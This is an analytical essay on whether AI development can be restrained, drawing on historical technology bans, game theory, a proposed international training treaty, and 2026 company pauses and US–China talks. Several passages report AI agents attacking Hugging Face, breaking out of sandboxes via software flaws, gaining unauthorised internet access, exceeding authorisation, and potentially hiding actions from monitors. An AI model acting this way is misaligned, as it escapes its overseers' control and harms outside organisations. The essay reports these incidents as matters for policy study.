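| A Pentagon programme for "machines that think" | The agency moved the money to practical computing in the early 1990s | Doubtful: the computers of the time weren't good enough |

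Sawmills are the oddest case. England never banned them, but investors believed it had, and that belief kept sawmills out of the country for a very long time, even though England's real ban on exporting machinery failed. Investors lost little by obeying the imagined ban, because England could saw its timber by hand or import it.

Critics of these lists object that engineers dropped many of the projects because they were impractical. That is a good objection to the copper needles, but it is weaker where danger made a project impractical. Pluto's radiation was alarming and also made it hard to test. American nuclear plants became expensive partly because regulators demanded more protection against accidents, which shows that safety requirements can make a dangerous technology uneconomic without banning it.

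Most of the cases also show delay rather than permanent restraint. Heninger says that most of his evidence is for pauses of about fifty years, which makes it useful for judging a pause of a century but not one of a thousand years. Maas suggests that early funding and attention for a rival approach may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, by decades. Nobody intended that delay, but a deliberate one, even if it lasted only a few decades, would be very valuable to people who think that AI needs more safety research first.

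### Is it easier to prevent an invention than its spread?

Heninger argues that new technologies in an industry usually come from one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors and suppliers have gathered over many years. If regulators destroy that cluster, it rarely moves intact to another country, and governments that break international rules tend not to attract inventors. Copying an existing technology is much easier, because the copier knows that it works and what it is good for, and can often buy the design or hire someone who has built one.

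England's machinery bans fit this claim, since they came after the invention. The history of nuclear weapons fits it too. Of the roughly ten states that have had them, Heninger counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. However, the secret Soviet weapons programme shows that a government can sometimes assemble its own cluster without being noticed.

For AI, the distinction means that it is too late to prevent the invention of today's models, but not of more capable ones that nobody has built. At first, building those will probably take huge numbers of chips and a few expert teams, which authorities can find. Heninger also challenges the assumption that training would keep getting cheaper at the present rate during a halt, because researchers and investors would leave a field in which they could no longer work freely. Progress in efficiency should then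 slow dramatically. This is a reasonable reply, since Erdil and Besiroglu's figures come from years of heavy investment, though demand for other uses would still drive improvements in chips.

Maas is cautious about what his list implies for AI. He finds that countries gave up technologies more readily when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. These conditions are missing or weak in AI, where several companies compete and can sell each intermediate model.

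### When competition makes the choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tries to explain why technology sometimes seems to develop by itself. Historians who study a single invention closely usually find people making choices that could have gone another way. Those who compare many societies over several centuries see them all end up with similar machines. Dafoe thinks both observations can be correct because they are made at different scales.

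He connects them through competition, in a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. A society can refuse a technology that would make it much richer or stronger, but its rivals may then conquer it, take its markets or frighten it into changing its mind. Eventually, most surviving societies have the technology, and its spread looks inevitable even though people made a decision at every step.

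If this account is right, restraint should last where a technology gives little advantage over rivals, or where there are no serious rivals. Tokugawa Japan had no serious rivals until 1853, and new nuclear plants would have given the United States little advantage over its own. Suppose that not building them reduced American growth by 0.1 percentage points a year (an invented figure, and probably a high one). After 45 years the economy would be about 4 per cent smaller than it could have been, a gap that no rival could exploit.

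By comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu consider growth of 30 per cent a year possible. If one of two equal economies grew at that rate and the other at 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times the size of the second after a decade. Few governments would accept falling that far behind for long, so on Dafoe's account a country could hardly hold back alone. But this prediction depends on growth that may never happen. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. The prediction also applies much less to individual uses of AI. A country that bans AI from reading employees' emotions gives up very little, so it could keep the ban indefinitely.

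Dafoe's account has a weakness too, because anyone can say afterwards that competition must have been strong if a technology spread and weak if it didn't. To test the account, researchers would have to estimate beforehand how much advantage a technology would give. Governments have to make the same estimate, and they can set it too high or too low. Fear of a rival's programme can lead them to race for something that turns out to be nearly useless.

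### Suleyman's change of emphasis

In 2023 Suleyman answered people who pointed to the regulation of cars, planes and medicines with "If only it were that simple." He sounded much more comfortable with the comparison in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* quotes him as saying that standards bodies, industry, the public and Congress had carefully thought through everything people now trust, and that regulating AI was "just the next step in that normal sequence of things". In the same interview, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*, he compared AI developers' responsibility to carmakers' responsibility for defective vehicles.

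This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since he had already called aircraft a success of containment in 2023. He had also begun to use "containment" in a narrower sense. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports a January post in which it means setting boundaries on an AI system and restricting its freedom to act. Cars support both of his positions, because regulators made them far safer but they still spread across the world. Their history is encouraging for efforts to make AI products safe, but not for efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands.

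Safety rules have also usually come after people were hurt. The United States didn't pass its main car safety law until 1966, about eighty years after Benz built his first car. By then, some 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. In 1938, the country began to require proof that new medicines were safe, after an untested one had killed about a hundred people.

By December 2026 Suleyman was asking for something stricter. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Cars, planes and medicines are poor precedents for not building a technology at all. Even a drug regulator lets a company invent a medicine before deciding whether anyone may sell it. Project Pluto is a closer precedent, because a government stopped it before anyone had a finished missile. But one government controlled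 the whole project and had a better weapon to use instead, and no AI developer is in that position.

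## Can rival companies and states hold back AI together?

If Dafoe is right about competition, a country that gives up a valuable technology alone will eventually change its mind or fall behind a rival. Restraint should last longer if the rivals hold back together. Whether they would want to depends on how dangerous they think the race is, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Two rivals, either companies or countries, each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 15. If both race, neither gets ahead. A catastrophe would lower each side's score by 1,000, whoever caused it. One racer creates a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, an expected loss of 20 for each side, and two racers create a 3 per cent risk, an expected loss of 30.

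| A rival's choice | Score if the other holds back | Score if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −35 |
| Race | −10 | −30 |

Each rival does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, a rival should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Even quite imperfect inspections could therefore give each rival enough confidence to hold back.

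Now suppose the risk is only 0.5 per cent with one racer and 1.5 per cent with two. Racing scores 5 rather than 0 if the other side holds back, and −15 rather than −20 if the other side races. So both race and get −15, although both would get 0 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even a rival who is sure that the other will hold back does better by racing. An agreement would need an expected penalty of more than 5 for racing.

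Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses these incentives in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than people assume, and that expecting a race can cause one, because a government that expects its rival to race will race too. He also describes a worse situation, in which one side doesn't believe in the danger. In the example, a rival who puts the risks at 0.5 and 1.5 per cent will race whatever the other side does. The other side then does best by racing too, even if it believes the risks are 2 and 3 per cent. Inspections can't fix this, because the two sides disagree about the danger.

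### A treaty to stop training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make one of the most detailed proposals for joint restraint in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think that building it with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction. The group includes Barnett, who listed the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

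The United States and China would lead the treaty. Countries could keep using existing AI models, but the treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation.

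Governments would enforce the limit by tracking new chips from the factory and searching for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of secret projects. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects. Carlsmith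 says more explicitly that the last resort might be cyberattacks or military strikes, and suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily hit them.

The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. If each of the 16 permitted chips does 500 trillion calculations a second, a realistic speed, together they would need about four years to reach 10^24 calculations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits, until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about as much computation as two years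 of ordinary progress.

Heninger argues that progress should slow during a halt, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith calculates that at recent rates a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A data centre is hard to hide, but a few dozen people improving algorithms can work almost anywhere, much as Soviet biologists hid their weapons research in what looked like vaccine plants. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He concludes that a large coalition could probably hold AI back for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

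He also points out that restarting would be hard. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without telling the company's competitors. An international regulator would employ people from rival states, and the United States would expect anything it showed the regulator to reach Beijing. A treaty that only requires a halt avoids this problem but leaves no agreed way to decide when AI has become safe enough to continue.

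Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their treaty, and they suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty, but they estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, that would probably gain a couple of years.

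### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its lead in atomic weapons. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control the raw materials for atomic energy and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wouldn't give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

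*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the bomb's spread.

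The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose partly passes this test. China would sit beside the United States on the executive council from the start. But countries could keep the chips and models they already had, and the United States has more of the best ones, so China might reasonably see a freeze as another way to preserve an American lead. Other countries would be in much the same position as states without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

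Secrecy caused trouble during and after the war. Toby Ord, another author in Hatz's review, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He infers that an AI developer can't count on a long secret lead to finish its safety work. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages the trust rivals need to cooperate.

Between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them. If AI causes a similar shock, a detailed treaty that nobody wants today could become useful, provided that someone has already written it.

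### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its safety policy and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. As in the example above, this makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race. But it also gives those rivals reason not to expect restraint from Anthropic when they are close behind.

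Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using riskier training environments for several weeks.

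OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of all its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

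These pauses show that a leading company can stop training when its own systems misbehave. They are much weaker evidence that rivals can stop together, because each company acted alone and briefly, and eleven days is a small part of a lead that lasts months. OpenAI announced its restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so a competitor that had paused alongside it could have waited three weeks without knowing that it had resumed.

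Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something closer to joint restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

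Evaluators inside a company could tell its rivals whether a pause was real, which would help with the trust problem in the stag hunt. They can also find problems the company has missed. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

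Coordinating the pace is harder, because American competition law might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as collusion. Companies would probably need the government's permission. The government has instead asked for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety, in a White House accord that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

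### What the United States and China agreed

A few days before the White House accord, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first meeting would take place by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The two countries also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack showed that such a channel works only if the sender knows it has caused an incident.

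Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never start a major military action without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement contains this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Nobody has said what counts as a major action or how either country could check that the other complies. In its account of the meeting, China promises more cooperation on AI in general terms (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

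Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing threatened to retaliate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new limits could test the improved relationship. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

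| Measure | Who accepted it or must obey it | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Nothing: each company decided when to stop and restart |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | A public promise |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Reputation and political pressure |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | A leaders' agreement, not a treaty |
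| Human involvement in military AI | Both leaders, by Bessent's account | Nothing in writing |
| American chip controls | Exporters | Criminal law |

The chip controls are the only legally binding measure here, and the United States imposes them on its rival, China. They may slow Chinese developers, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any American proposal for joint limits is meant to keep China behind.

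### The case against slowing down

Trump has been clear that he doesn't want to slow American developers. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes his reason for caution, that "whoever wins SI wins."

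Somebody who believes this may accept Amodei's estimate of the danger and still want to race. In the first version of the example, if racing alone gained 30 instead of 10, it would score 10 even after the 2 per cent risk, and racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. So people who want a halt have to convince governments that winning is worth less than they think, or that the risk outweighs the gain.

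Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. Better models help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. But he is wrong that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Delaying a model is a reasonable way to handle faults that a company can find before release, but it is less reassuring when the danger arises during training or when a competitor sees the same evidence and carries on. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November. VOA quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humans would keep control of a superintelligence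 a thousand times smarter than they are.

Other opponents argue that delay kills people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

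Carlsmith summarises a more careful version of this argument, which Bostrom made in 2026. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom finds that a pause of a few years at most is usually worthwhile, even if the risk from AI starts out very high. Whether to keep waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so for people alive today, an extra year of delay is roughly worth it if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if safety research would cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent in a year, but not once another year would cut it by only half a point.

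Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations, who lose everything if humanity dies out but lose little from a delay. For them, he weighs the pause against other disasters that could end civilisation, such as engineered pandemics, and puts that risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. The break-even point is then much lower, so a pause of several years is easier to justify. Both calculations generously assume that superintelligence would remove these other dangers entirely. Less powerful AI could also improve medicine during a pause, which would reduce the harm from waiting.

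The argument that delaying AI leads to deaths is a good objection to an indefinite halt, or to demanding proof of perfect safety before restarting, but a weak objection to a short pause at a dangerous moment, as long as researchers make real progress during it.

Carlsmith worries more that an international halt could concentrate power. A body strong enough to stop every AI project in the world might end up running the only one, and democracies that paused could lose their lead to dictatorships. Scher and colleagues reply that the race is already concentrating power, since a handful of people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if nobody abuses the halt, but the treaty would create inspection and enforcement powers that could outlast the reasons for it.

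### Who is "we"?

Suleyman wants treaties too. In their review for Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs object that he keeps saying what "we" must do, but uses "we" variously for himself and his co-author, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. They doubt that American or European leadership would be enough to create global rules, and ask whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They also criticise his call for an Apollo programme on AI safety, because putting a man on the moon was an engineering problem, whereas making AI safe worldwide also means settling conflicts between people.

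Suleyman anticipated part of this. He writes in the book that "there is no functional 'we'" at present, and proposes, "let's build one." His ninth step relies on popular movements to build it. Public pressure does exist. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But a movement in democracies puts much less pressure on Beijing than on Washington.

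Joint restraint could begin before every country takes part. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban helped bring in reluctant countries, and the United States and China together could put similar pressure on anyone who needs advanced chips. The two countries would first have to agree on the danger, and then let each other's inspectors into their data centres. In 2026 they agreed to warn each other when something goes wrong.
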